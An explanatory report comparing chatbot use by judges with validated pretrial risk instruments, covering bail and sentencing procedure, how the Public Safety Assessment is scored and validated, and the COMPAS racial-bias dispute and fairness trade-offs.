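# General-purpose chatbots and validated risk instruments in judicial decisions

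## Two kinds of machine advice to judges

Judges in criminal cases decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, and later how to punish those who are convicted. In many American courts, and some elsewhere, judges have for years had a statistical score on file when making these decisions. The score comes from a risk instrument, a fixed scoring rule built from past cases that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or face a new arrest. Since 2023, some judges have also put questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT, general-purpose products that nobody built or tested for court decisions. Risk instruments and chatbots produce their advice in different ways, and courts hold them to different standards.

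### The decision before trial

Soon after an arrest, a judge or another judicial officer must decide what happens to the accused until the case ends. Under the US federal bail statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *18 USC 3142*, the main choices are release on a promise to return, release on conditions such as a curfew, regular reporting or a bond, and detention until trial. The judge must start from release and may add only the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably assure that the defendant returns to court and endangers nobody. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* notes that reasonable assurance is not a guarantee. The judge can order detention only after a hearing, at which the defendant has a right to a lawyer, and must give written reasons. Siegler's *Freedom Denied*, a study of more than 600 federal bail hearings, quotes the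 Supreme Court's principle that liberty is the norm and detention before trial is the "carefully limited exception".

The decision whether to detain a defendant before trial is largely a forecast. Under the federal statute, the judge must consider the charge, the strength of the evidence and many personal facts, including family ties, employment, money, length of residence, drug use, criminal record and past attendance at court. For some serious charges, the law presumes detention unless the defendant can rebut it. Otherwise, the statute doesn't assign weights to these factors, so the judge alone must decide how much a steady job should count against two missed court dates.

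There is seldom much time to do so. *Requiring Written Bail Determinations* (Smith, 2026) describes hearings in Harris County, Texas, based on a federal court's 2017 findings. Up to 45 people appeared in turn by video, for one or two minutes each, almost never with a lawyer. Hearing officers mostly applied a schedule that set bail amounts by offence. When judges reviewed those amounts a day later, they changed fewer than 1% of them in misdemeanour cases. In The Bail Project's *When Judges Have Little Time and Less Data*, Pierre Bergeron, a former Ohio appellate judge, says that usually nobody introduces any evidence. The Bail Project campaigns against cash bail, but researchers who timed hearings in court found something similar. *Some Observations* (Stemen and Griffin) reports that bond hearings in four Illinois counties typically took four to six minutes before a 2023 reform, and that judges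 gave no reasons for between 49% and 88% of their decisions, depending on the county. When judges in Cook County, which includes Chicago, did give reasons, they most often cited the defendant's risk score and whether the defendant was on parole or probation. After the reform, hearings in which prosecutors sought detention ran longer, with medians of 10 to 30 minutes, and judges in those hearings always gave reasons. A ready-made number is likely to matter more in a five-minute hearing than in a thirty-minute one, because the judge has less other information to weigh against it.

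A defendant wrongly released before trial may disappear or hurt someone, while one wrongly detained may lose a job or a home, and may plead guilty just to get out. Smith cites research on Harris County by Paul Heaton, Sandra Mayson and Megan Stevenson, who found that detention made a guilty plea 25% more likely. They estimated that about 17% of the detained misdemeanour defendants who pleaded guilty would not have been convicted if they had been free before trial. India's courts are under pressure too, with about 55 million pending cases and hundreds of thousands of people held awaiting a verdict, according to Pandit and Zaffar (2026), in *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern*.

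Sentencing happens after the defendant has pleaded guilty or lost at trial, so the presumption of innocence no longer applies. In the federal system, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing* (2025), a probation officer interviews the defendant, investigates the offence and writes a report. Both sides receive the report at least 35 days before the hearing and can dispute it. The judge then calculates an advisory range from the offence and the criminal record, and weighs seven factors set by Congress. The aim is a sentence that is sufficient but no greater than necessary, which depends on both what the person did and what they may do next. A risk score is therefore relevant to a smaller part of the sentencing decision than of the bail decision, and the parties have weeks to contest it, compared with minutes at a bail hearing.

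### How each kind of advice comes about

The Pretrial Justice Institute's *Pretrial Risk Assessment 101* describes a typical pretrial risk instrument as a one-page form with seven to ten questions on topics such as the current charge, earlier convictions, missed court dates, housing and work. Developers weight each answer by how strongly it correlated with missed court dates or new arrests in past cases. The sum of the weights gives a score or a risk level. The Public Safety Assessment, a widely used American instrument, uses nine factors and converts the points into scales of one to six, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

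Because this procedure is so narrow, two defendants with the same answers get the same score, whoever fills in the form and whichever judge reads it. If the weights are public, a defence lawyer can recalculate the score by hand. Because the rule stays fixed, researchers can apply it to thousands of people and count how many at each risk level later missed court.

Such counts describe groups and leave much uncertain about any one person. In a Virginia study that the Pretrial Justice Institute cites, 92.9% of defendants classed as low risk completed their release without a failure, but so did 68% of those classed as high risk. At those rates, a judge who detained everyone in the high-risk group would jail roughly two people who would have succeeded for each one who would have failed. The institute therefore treats the score as an anchor for the judge's decision. It expects judges to depart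 from the score at times, which practitioners call an override, and recommends that they record why.

A chatbot takes any typed question, with no form to fill in, and returns fluent text. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which applies to judges in England and Wales, defines a chatbot as a program that simulates human conversation using generative AI, meaning AI that produces new content. A language model, the trained system underneath the product, generates the text.

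A language model builds its answer one piece at a time, each piece being a word or part of a word. During training, a computer runs through an enormous quantity of text and adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the next piece well. Developers then train it further to give useful replies. When a judge types a question, the model calculates a probability for every possible next piece, selects one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the answer is complete. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same question can produce different answers. Many current products also search the web or a document collection first and give the model what they find, and many have the model write out long working before the final answer. Both changes reduce errors, but the model still produces the answer by predicting text.

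The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns that a chatbot produces the most likely combination of words, which is not necessarily the most accurate answer, and that its output can include cases and quotations that do not exist. The designers of a risk instrument decide once which facts count, whereas a judge using a chatbot decides each time which facts to type and how to phrase them, and any of these choices may affect the reply. The company behind the chatbot can also replace the model without changing the product's name, so earlier test results may describe a model that is no longer in use.

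### Five things a judge might ask a chatbot for

Because a chatbot accepts any question, "using a chatbot" can mean quite different things. A judge might ask it to research the law, define a word, estimate a fact, write a draft, or give a view on outcome or risk.

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that legal research, or finding out what statutes and earlier cases provide, is the most common use of AI among the federal judges who answered its survey, although they use products made for lawyers more often than general chatbots. In a much-discussed Indian bail case, the judge asked ChatGPT to summarise case law on bail after unusually cruel assaults, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in the courtroom*. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary advise judges against using AI tools to find law that they cannot verify independently.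 A clerk can at least check a research answer the same afternoon, by finding out whether the case exists and supports the point.

The Eleventh Circuit case *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024) concerned whether an insurance policy for "landscaping" covered the installation of an in-ground trampoline. In a separate opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom described asking ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" after dictionaries had left it unclear. He argued that language models learn from vast amounts of everyday writing and so may capture how ordinary people use a term. Such an answer should be compared with a dictionary or a survey of speakers, because no defendant's later conduct could confirm or refute it.

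A factual estimate is about the world rather than the law. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), judges of the D.C. Court of Appeals disagreed about whether the government had proved that a dog left in a parked car on a hot day had been at risk. The dissenting judge had consulted ChatGPT about hot cars. The majority responded by asking ChatGPT what a ten-year-old Dodge Intrepid in decent condition would have been worth in 2012, and it estimated $3,000 to $5,000. Yet in an earlier case involving such a car, the same court had held that the evidence did not prove a value of even $1,000. ChatGPT's estimate may well have been sensible, but the majority's point was that a confident estimate is no substitute for evidence that the parties have had a chance to challenge.

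A draft is text that the judge means to edit and sign. Judge Howard, who wrote separately in the same case, suggested that an AI tool could write a first version of the facts, state the controlling law and even attempt some analysis, but warned that confidential deliberations could leak if the product trained on what the judge typed in. Smith wants judges to write out their reasons for setting bail because the effort makes them engage with the law and the defendant. If a chatbot writes the reasons, the order may look just as careful even though the judge has not made that effort.

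Finally, a judge might ask a chatbot for a view on outcome or risk, such as whether to detain a defendant or how likely the defendant is to miss court. Only here does the chatbot do the same job as a risk instrument. A Bolivian court came close to asking for an outcome in 2023. According to The Christian Science Monitor, constitutional judges asked ChatGPT during a hearing whether journalists had a legitimate public interest in posting photos of a woman without her consent. ChatGPT answered that this violated her privacy and dignity, and the judges ordered the photos taken down. No later event could show whether that advice was correct. Researchers can, however, check forecasts, such as a 30% chance that a defendant will miss court, by collecting many of them and comparing them with what the defendants did. Forecasts are therefore the only chatbot answers whose accuracy can be compared directly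 with that of a risk score. Most documented use by judges is for research and drafting. For those uses, and for word meanings and factual estimates, it is more useful to compare oversight, meaning who checked the tool, who checked the answer, and whether the parties knew about it.

A judge who asks a chatbot about a word or a fact can easily go on to ask about the issue the court must decide. Newsom also asked whether installing a trampoline counted as landscaping, which was close to the question the parties were litigating, and conceded that this might have been a mistake. The dissenting judge in *Ross* moved from a question about heat to one about guilt, asking whether ChatGPT could say "beyond a reasonable doubt" that the hot car posed a strong likelihood of harm. The National Law Review reports that it answered yes. In both cases the court's decision rested on other grounds, and the judges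 published what they had asked. Judges cannot make the same shift with a risk instrument, because it does not take free-form questions.

### Why the comparison arises

People expect three checks on such tools. Validation tests an instrument's scores against what later happened to the people scored, preferably where the court uses the instrument. A fairness audit compares the scores and their errors across groups, such as racial groups or men and women. Disclosure means telling the parties or the public that a court used a tool, what went into it and how it works. The reason for these checks is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, or to miss what the machine missed.

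Most of these duties apply to risk instruments, even though each instrument answers only one narrow question and a chatbot will answer any. The Pretrial Justice Institute recommends that each jurisdiction validate an instrument on its own population and regularly revalidate it, and in many places such checks are compulsory. Chatbots usually come into use in chambers without any such checks. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary make judges personally responsible for what is issued in their name and require them to check AI output before relying on it, but judges have no general obligation to describe the research behind a judgment.

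One reason for this is that a risk instrument normally comes into use through an official decision. In 2011, for example, Kentucky's legislature required that one be used before a defendant's first appearance. A public body has chosen the instrument, applies it to everyone, and can be told to test it. By contrast, a judge can consult a chatbot on their own initiative, and there may be no record of it. Another reason is that courts don't validate dictionaries or a law clerk's memory either. Newsom pointed out in the *Snell* concurrence that dictionary editors also make choices readers cannot see, and that judges rarely explain why they preferred one definition to another.

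That is a fair defence of lighter duties when a chatbot serves as a dictionary or a research aid whose answers the judge can check, but not when it makes a forecast about a defendant. A judge who asks a chatbot how likely someone is to miss court gets a number that resembles a risk score and can affect the defendant's liberty in the same way, and nobody in the courtroom can check it during a five-minute hearing.

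## How a pretrial risk score is built and tested

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is one of the easier risk instruments to follow from start to finish because its scoring rules are public and researchers have tested it in several states.

### From court records to a score

The PSA's developers began with about 1.5 million cases from more than 300 American jurisdictions, of which some 750,000 were suitable for analysis, according to *The Public Safety Assessment* by DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues. They compared hundreds of facts about past defendants with what those defendants did after release, and kept the ones that best predicted three outcomes: missing court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. A fact also had to fit earlier research and be available from official records, without an interview. The developers left out housing, schooling and employment, which several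 other instruments use, to reduce the risk of bias against poor people and people of colour. They then checked the instrument on more than 500,000 further cases, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which provides courts with guides and training for the PSA.

Nine factors remained. One is the defendant's age at arrest. Two others are whether the current charge is violent and whether another charge was already pending. Three cover earlier convictions for misdemeanours, felonies and violent crimes. Two cover missed court dates, one for the past two years and one for before that. The last is an earlier sentence of at least 14 days in jail or prison. The score for each of the three outcomes uses its own selection of these factors and its own point values.

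Take an invented defendant, a 30-year-old man whom police arrest for felony theft. He is awaiting trial on another charge and has one misdemeanour conviction. He missed a hearing eight months ago and another one four years ago. The scoring tables of the Laura and John Arnold Foundation give him these points for failure to appear:

| Factor | Possible points | This defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Charge pending at the time of arrest | 0 or 1 | 1 |
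| Any earlier conviction | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 0 for none, 2 for one, 4 for two or more | 2 |
| Missed court date more than two years ago | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Total | 0 to 7 | 5 |

A second table converts the total to the final score. No points gives a score of 1, one point gives 2, two points give 3, three or four points give 4, five or six points give 5, and seven points give 6. The defendant therefore scores 5.

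The new-arrest scale works the same way, with seven factors and up to 13 points. A pending charge adds the most points, three. The defendant gets three points for his pending charge, one for his conviction and one for his recent missed court date, and the total of five converts to a score of 4. For violence, the PSA reports only whether a flag is present. A defendant is flagged at four points or more, and a violent current charge adds two. This defendant has two points, one for the pending charge and one for the conviction, so he is not flagged.

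Small differences in the record can change the score considerably. Under Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), a missed date counts only if the court responded to it, for example by issuing a warrant. It doesn't count if the defendant was in jail, but it does count if he says he was in hospital, although staff can mention this to the judge. If the court had listed two of his cases for the morning he missed eight months ago, that absence would count as two, raising his total to seven points and his score to 6. If the absence had happened 25 months ago instead, his total would fall to three points and his score to 4.

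To avoid human error, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits court staff from adding up the points by hand and requires an automated system. Each report must also show the person's result on all nine factors, so the defence can see where a score came from.

### From a score to a recommendation

Each jurisdiction that uses the PSA writes its own table, usually called a release conditions matrix, that attaches a recommendation to each combination of scores. The PSA itself does not recommend release or detention. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reproduces the table for Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque. Its rows show the score for missing court, and its columns show the score for a new arrest. The recommendations range from release without supervision to four levels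 of pretrial monitoring.

The invented defendant's scores of 5 and 4 lead to a recommendation of monitoring level 3. If the court had scheduled two of his cases for the morning he missed, he would get level 4. If he had missed that hearing 25 months ago, he would get level 2.

Until April 2023, the strictest cells in the Bernalillo table were labeled "Detain or Release with Maximum Conditions". Officials changed the label to level 4 because they had never meant the PSA to recommend detention, but they did not change the supervision. Which conditions to attach to a score is a policy choice, and another county may choose different ones for the same scores. No validation study can show that level 3 is the right response to a score of 5.

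### Ranking people and stating their risk

Researchers usually sum up an instrument's accuracy in a single number, the AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who attended, with a tie counting as half.

Suppose a court releases five people. Two of them, with scores of 5 and 3, miss court. The other three, with scores of 4, 3 and 1, attend. There are six ways to pair someone who missed court with someone who attended. The person who missed court with a 5 scored higher than all three who attended, which makes three correct pairs. The person who missed court with a 3 scored higher than one of them, the same as another and lower than the third, which makes one and a half, since a tie counts as half. The AUC is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75.

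The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it does not measure calibration, which is how closely the predicted risks match the observed rates. Suppose an instrument gives 100 people a 10% risk of missing court and another 100 people a 30% risk. If 10 people in the first group and 30 in the second miss court, the instrument is perfectly calibrated, and its AUC is 0.66. Now suppose a second court uses the instrument for two groups with the same sizes and scores, but 20 and 60 people miss court. The stated risks would mislead a judge there because the true risks are twice as high, yet the AUC rises to 0.71 because the gap between the two groups' rates has widened.

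The PSA gives no percentages. A score of 5 ranks a defendant relative to others, and only outcome data can show how often people with that score miss court. Three studies provide such data. DeMichele and colleagues followed 164,597 cases in Kentucky in which judges released the defendant, with bookings from July 2013 to December 2014. Severson and Ferguson followed 22,387 felony cases in Bernalillo County from 2017 to 2023. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, analysed 10,872 felony cases from two other New Mexico districts. The table shows the share of people at each score who missed court. The Bernalillo column combines the counts that Severson and Ferguson give for each cell of the county's matrix.

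| Score for failure to appear | Kentucky (DeMichele and colleagues) | Bernalillo County (Severson and Ferguson) | Two other New Mexico districts (Severson and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 15.5% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 13.9% | 23.7% | 27.2% |
| 4 | 19.8% | 30.4% | 36.7% |
| 5 | 26.5% | 37.6% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 32.1% | 45.3% | 51.5% |

In all three places the rate rises with every step in the score, so the score ranks people sensibly. But a score of 5, which the invented defendant received, corresponded to a 27% rate of missed court dates in Kentucky and a 50% rate in the two New Mexico districts. Part of the difference may come from the mix of cases, since the New Mexico studies cover only felonies. A Kentucky judge who used the New Mexico percentages would still think defendants with that score were nearly twice as likely to miss court as they actually were.

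The rate also rises unevenly from one score to the next. In the two New Mexico districts, it jumps by 13 percentage points between scores of 4 and 5 and then hardly changes between 5 and 6. Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) found weak evidence of similar unevenness on this scale in that county. A judge should therefore not assume that the difference in risk between a 5 and a 6 is the same as between a 4 and a 5.

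Rates can also change over time within one court. In Bernalillo County, 19.7% of defendants missed court in cases opened before mid-March 2020, and 29.7% did so in cases opened between then and early May 2023. Severson and Ferguson think the main cause was probably a March 2022 state Supreme Court order requiring extra status hearings for defendants who were not in custody, which gave them more chances to miss one. The points system had not changed and still ranked defendants by risk, but percentages calculated from the earlier cases would have been too low for the later ones.

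### How accurate the PSA has proved

Severson and colleagues set out in 2025 to test the PSA across New Mexico. They received 53,268 cases from six judicial districts but could use only a fifth of them. They excluded cases in which the defendant had stayed in jail throughout, had incomplete outcome records, or had spent less than three days at liberty before the case closed. They also excluded four districts because they didn't trust the jail data. Jail release logs were missing for at least 40.5% of cases, and many of the rest were handwritten or badly scanned.

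That left the First District, around Santa Fe, and the Thirteenth, which covers Sandoval, Cibola and Valencia counties and supplied three-quarters of the cases. A few passages of the study name the Eleventh or Twelfth District instead, but its tables and appendix confirm the Thirteenth. When the researchers looked up court records themselves, the records matched the official data on missed dates in 99% of cases. The study describes its sample as people released before trial, yet one of its tables lists only 83.4% of them as released. If the others were in jail, they could not have chosen to miss court, and the attendance figures are somewhat too favourable.

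Within this sample, 90% of people with the lowest score for missing court appeared as required, compared with 48.5% of those with the highest. The share with no new arrest or charge fell from 92% at the lowest new-arrest score to 59.6% at the highest. The violence flag was much less informative. Only 12.7% of flagged defendants faced a new violent charge, compared with 4.7% of the rest. Because most people carry no flag, unflagged defendants still accounted for roughly seven in ten of the new violent cases. Severson and colleagues suggest that violence is harder to predict because it is rare, and that a yes-or-no flag discards some of the information in the underlying points.

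The next table compares the AUCs from this study with earlier ones. It includes the first Bernalillo County test, reported in *Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Validation Study, Report in Brief* (Ferguson, De La Cerda and colleagues, 2021). Severson and Ferguson restate the AUCs from that test.

| Study | Cases | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky (DeMichele and colleagues) | 164,597 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.664 |
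| Bernalillo County, 2021 (Ferguson and colleagues) | 10,289 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Bernalillo County, 2024 (Severson and Ferguson) | 22,387 | 0.664 | 0.636 | 0.571 |
| First and Thirteenth Districts, 2025 (Severson and colleagues) | 10,872 | 0.713 | 0.678 | 0.584 |

For missed court dates and new arrests, the AUCs mostly fall between 0.64 and 0.71, which is clearly better than guessing but far from reliable. Some summaries differ slightly from the original results. Severson and Ferguson give the 2024 range as 0.58 to 0.69 in their conclusion, but their results run from 0.571 to 0.668. The 2025 study lists higher AUCs for Kentucky than the Kentucky researchers reported.

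Kentucky's AUC of 0.664 for violence describes the full six-point violence scale, which the PSA does not report to judges. The counts that DeMichele and colleagues publish imply an AUC of about 0.56 for the violence flag alone. In Kentucky, 3.0% of flagged defendants had a new violent arrest, three times the 1.0% rate among the others, but 97% of flagged defendants had no such arrest.

The verbal labels in these studies also deserve some caution. Severson and Ferguson call an AUC between 0.55 and 0.63 "fair", while the 2025 study calls nearly the same range "poor", though both cite the 2013 benchmarks by Desmarais and Singh. A court that read only the labels might conclude that the violence flag had got worse, when its AUC was slightly higher.

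Local tests can also show whether each factor is useful. Being 22 or younger adds two points to the new-arrest scale, as much as an earlier sentence to incarceration. But age was not correlated with new arrests in Kentucky, and the correlation was close to zero in Bernalillo County. Severson and Ferguson advised New Mexico's court administrators to study the factor further and then, if feasible, cut its points, change the age limits or drop it. That may be difficult, because the PSA's terms require users to score all nine factors. It might also be a mistake elsewhere in the state, since age at arrest was the strongest predictor of new arrests in the 2025 sample. Ferguson and colleagues, and later Severson and Ferguson, also tested how the PSA performs for different racial groups. The 2025 study could not do this because it lacked data on race or ethnicity for 64.6% of its sample.

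### What validation cannot show

All these failure rates are calculated only from defendants whom judges released. In Kentucky, 31.5% of defendants stayed in jail until their cases ended, and nobody can know how many of them would have come to court. Judges do not choose whom to detain at random. If they detain the defendants who seem most likely to flee, the people they release with a score of 6 are more dependable than everyone with that score taken together, and the observed rate understates the risk for the whole group.

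Suppose 100 defendants score 6 and the judge detains 40 of them. Of the 60 who are released, 30 miss court, so the observed rate is 50%. If all 100 had been released, the rate could have been anywhere from 30%, if none of the 40 detained defendants had missed court, to 70%, if all of them had. The rate within that range cannot be determined from the data.

Supervision also complicates the figures, because courts tend to watch people with high scores more closely. If the supervision works, these people will miss fewer court dates than they otherwise would. After adjusting for supervision, time at liberty, demographic characteristics and differences between courts, Severson and colleagues still found that each step up the scale was associated with about 25% lower odds of appearing. This makes it less likely that the pattern merely reflects how courts treat people with different scores, but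 no adjustment can show what people who never left jail would have done if released.

Arrest is an imperfect measure of crime. The PSA's scoring manual counts any arrest, citation or summons during release for an offence that could bring jail time, even if no conviction follows. The measure therefore includes people arrested by mistake and misses those who commit crimes without being caught. DeMichele and colleagues discuss the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's objection that heavier policing of some communities produces longer criminal records there. Heavier policing can also produce more new arrests. When it affects both the records used to calculate scores and the arrests used to test them, scores can match arrests well in a validation study even if neither accurately measures people's conduct.

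The category of new criminal activity is also very broad. In Bernalillo County, about 30% of people with the highest new-arrest score received a new charge, but only 18% were charged with a felony, and under 3% with one of the three most serious classes of felony. Across all scores, half of those with a new charge faced a less serious charge than their original one. A judge who hears "high risk of new criminal activity" may imagine something much worse. Failure to appear is similarly broad, since the data don't distinguish a person who fled the state from one who mixed up the date.

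Even with perfect data, an AUC of this size would leave many errors about individuals. At 0.713, the best result in the table, the score puts a randomly chosen pair in the wrong order nearly three times in ten, counting each tie as half an error. People with low scores also miss court dates. In Kentucky, 48% of the cases with a missed court date involved people with scores of 1 to 3, because so many defendants have low scores.

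### The comparison with unaided judgment

Defenders of risk instruments reply that judges usually make more mistakes without a score. Severson and colleagues state that research consistently finds that pretrial instruments predict outcomes such as violent reoffending and pretrial crime better than clinical judgment, meaning a professional's unstructured assessment. They add that people who decide without an instrument face the same uncertainty and may bring their own biases.

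The reply is partly fair, because a court that discards the score still has to forecast. But these studies offer less evidence for it than its confident wording suggests. Severson and colleagues cite two works in support, Slobogin (2023) and Goossens and colleagues (2024), but made no comparison of their own. Neither the Kentucky nor the Bernalillo County researchers measured how well judges would have forecast the same outcomes unaided. This is hard to test with ordinary court records, because judges rarely write down a probability and outcomes are visible only for the people they released.

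DeMichele and colleagues also describe an early experiment, the Manhattan Bail Project of 1961, in which the Vera Institute of Justice found that using a risk instrument led to more releases and better court attendance than a schedule that set bail by the charge. That result is evidence against bail schedules like the one in Harris County, but weaker evidence about judges who have the time and information to consider a defendant properly. Most bail decisions happen in short hearings, where a score with an AUC of 0.65 or 0.70 plausibly improves on a hurried impression, but these validation studies do not establish by how much.

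## How risk scores are checked for bias

An instrument that ranks defendants reasonably well overall can still make different mistakes about different groups. Much of the argument over how to check for this goes back to COMPAS, a proprietary instrument from Northpointe, and to two analyses of the same Florida data.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10, using their answers to a questionnaire. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of scores from Broward County, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores through a public records request, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for new arrests over the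 next two years. They ignored traffic tickets and arrests for missing court hearings. They counted a medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

The table gives their results, with base rates calculated from the counts they published.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate: share with a new arrest | 51% | 39% |
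| False positive rate: share of those without a new arrest who had scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of those with a new arrest who had scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those with medium or high scores who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who had no new arrest, 805 of 1,795 Black defendants had scored medium or high, compared with 349 of 1,488 white defendants. After adjusting for criminal record, age, sex and later reoffending, ProPublica found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to score medium or high.

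Northpointe replied that a given score meant much the same thing for both races, so a judge could read a score of 7 the same way for a Black defendant and a white one. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes two forms of this defence. Northpointe showed that people above the cutoff reoffended at similar rates whatever their race (see the last row of the table). A separate team led by Anthony Flores found that the scores were calibrated across their range for both races. The defence did not extend to sex. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with high scores reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men, so the same label overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

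*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that ProPublica's two-year sample mistakenly included too many reoffenders, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake makes medium and high scores look more reliable than they were but hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the racial gap in errors remains. Anyone who uses the published file to test another method, as researchers have done with language models, needs to correct the inflated rate.

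### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica started with the people who had no new arrest and counted how many COMPAS had scored as risky. Northpointe started with the people whom COMPAS had scored as risky and counted how many had a new arrest. Chouldechova showed that a simple identity connects the two results:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people labelled high risk who reoffend. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders labelled low risk. FPR is the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders labelled high risk.

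The identity follows from counting people. Out of every 1,000 people, 1,000 × p reoffend, and the instrument correctly labels a fraction 1−FNR of them high risk. For each correct high-risk label, there are (1−PPV)/PPV incorrect ones. Dividing the number of incorrect high-risk labels by the 1,000 × (1−p) people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

Suppose an instrument has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate (FNR) of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people, but 50% of one group and 30% of the other reoffend.

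| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders labelled high risk | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high risk | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

In both groups, 60% of people labeled high risk reoffend, and the instrument labels 60% of reoffenders high risk. Yet a person who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be labeled high risk in the group with the higher base rate of reoffending. That group contains more reoffenders, so the instrument labels more people in it high risk. Since 40% of these labels are wrong in either group, that group also has more wrong labels, spread over fewer non-reoffenders.

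Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, the average score for reoffenders is the same in both groups, and the average score for non-reoffenders is also the same in both groups. A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts every outcome perfectly. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to a judge's own estimates of risk.

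In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending, and COMPAS's predictions were far from perfect. Northpointe could have equalised some of the error rates, but this would have had drawbacks. Chouldechova calculated that lowering the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level, while keeping the labels equally reliable for both races, would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended, up from the actual 28%. Setting a different cutoff for each race can narrow the racial gap in both kinds of error, and Chouldechova thinks this may be preferable in some cases, but a high-risk label would then mean a different chance of reoffending depending on the defendant's race.

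The gap can still do harm, even though the identity explains why some gap had to exist. Suppose a court jailed everyone with a medium or high score for 30 days and released everyone else. With Broward's false positive rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend about six days longer in jail, on average, than white defendants who would not have. Among defendants with no new arrest, Chouldechova found that the odds of a medium or high score were 1.7 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, even after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

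How much false positives matter depends on what a court does with the score. If a high score leads to a text message reminder, a false positive does the defendant little harm, and it is reasonable to care mainly about calibration. If a high score leads to detention, people wrongly labelled high risk lose their liberty, and a court that checks only calibration will not see how much more often this happens to some groups than to others.

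### How researchers audit the PSA

Researchers who audit the Public Safety Assessment for bias usually begin by calculating the AUC for each group to see whether the scores rank people by risk equally well. They then use regression, which estimates how the chance of an outcome changes with the score, to test whether a given score corresponds to the same chance in every group. If Black and white defendants with a score of 4 miss court at different rates, the score understates the risk for one group relative to the other. The regression can also show whether each extra point raises the risk more for one group than for another, which researchers call an interaction between group and score.

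*Testing Predictive Biases at the Intersection of Race-Ethnicity and Sex*, by DeMichele, Silver and colleagues at RTI International, a research institute, applied these tests in three counties in two states. DeMichele also led the Kentucky validation study. The sample contained 26,336 people whom the counties booked and released in 2017 and 2018. None of the counties used the PSA at the time, so the researchers calculated the scores later from official records. One advantage is that the scores could not have altered the outcomes by influencing who got supervision. The team compared white, Black and Hispanic men and women, although only one county had recorded who was Hispanic.

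DeMichele, Silver and colleagues made 42 comparisons of AUCs and found one statistically significant difference. In one county, the PSA's scale for missing court had an AUC of 0.685 for white women and 0.603 for Black men. They also ran 36 regressions and found one significant interaction, for new arrests among Black men in the same county. They conclude that the PSA predicts consistently across the six groups.

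The evidence is reassuring but less comprehensive than the count of 36 suggests. Only nine of the 36 regressions could have detected an interaction, because the team ran four for each outcome in each county and included the interaction in just one of the four. They also set a strict threshold for significance, which reduces false alarms but makes real differences easier to miss, especially in small groups. In discussing the interaction they did find, they describe the scale as underpredicting new arrests for Black men, but their detailed results show this only at low scores. At high scores, where courts impose the strictest conditions, Black men were less likely to have a new arrest than white men with the same score, so the scale overstated Black men's risk relative to white men's.

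Arnold Ventures, the philanthropic organisation behind the PSA, paid for the study, although the researchers say the conclusions are their own and they had no part in developing the instrument. Their review of earlier work includes a less favourable result from Kentucky, where the scales for new arrests and new violent arrests worked equally well for Black and white defendants, but the scale for missed court appearances predicted significantly better for white defendants.

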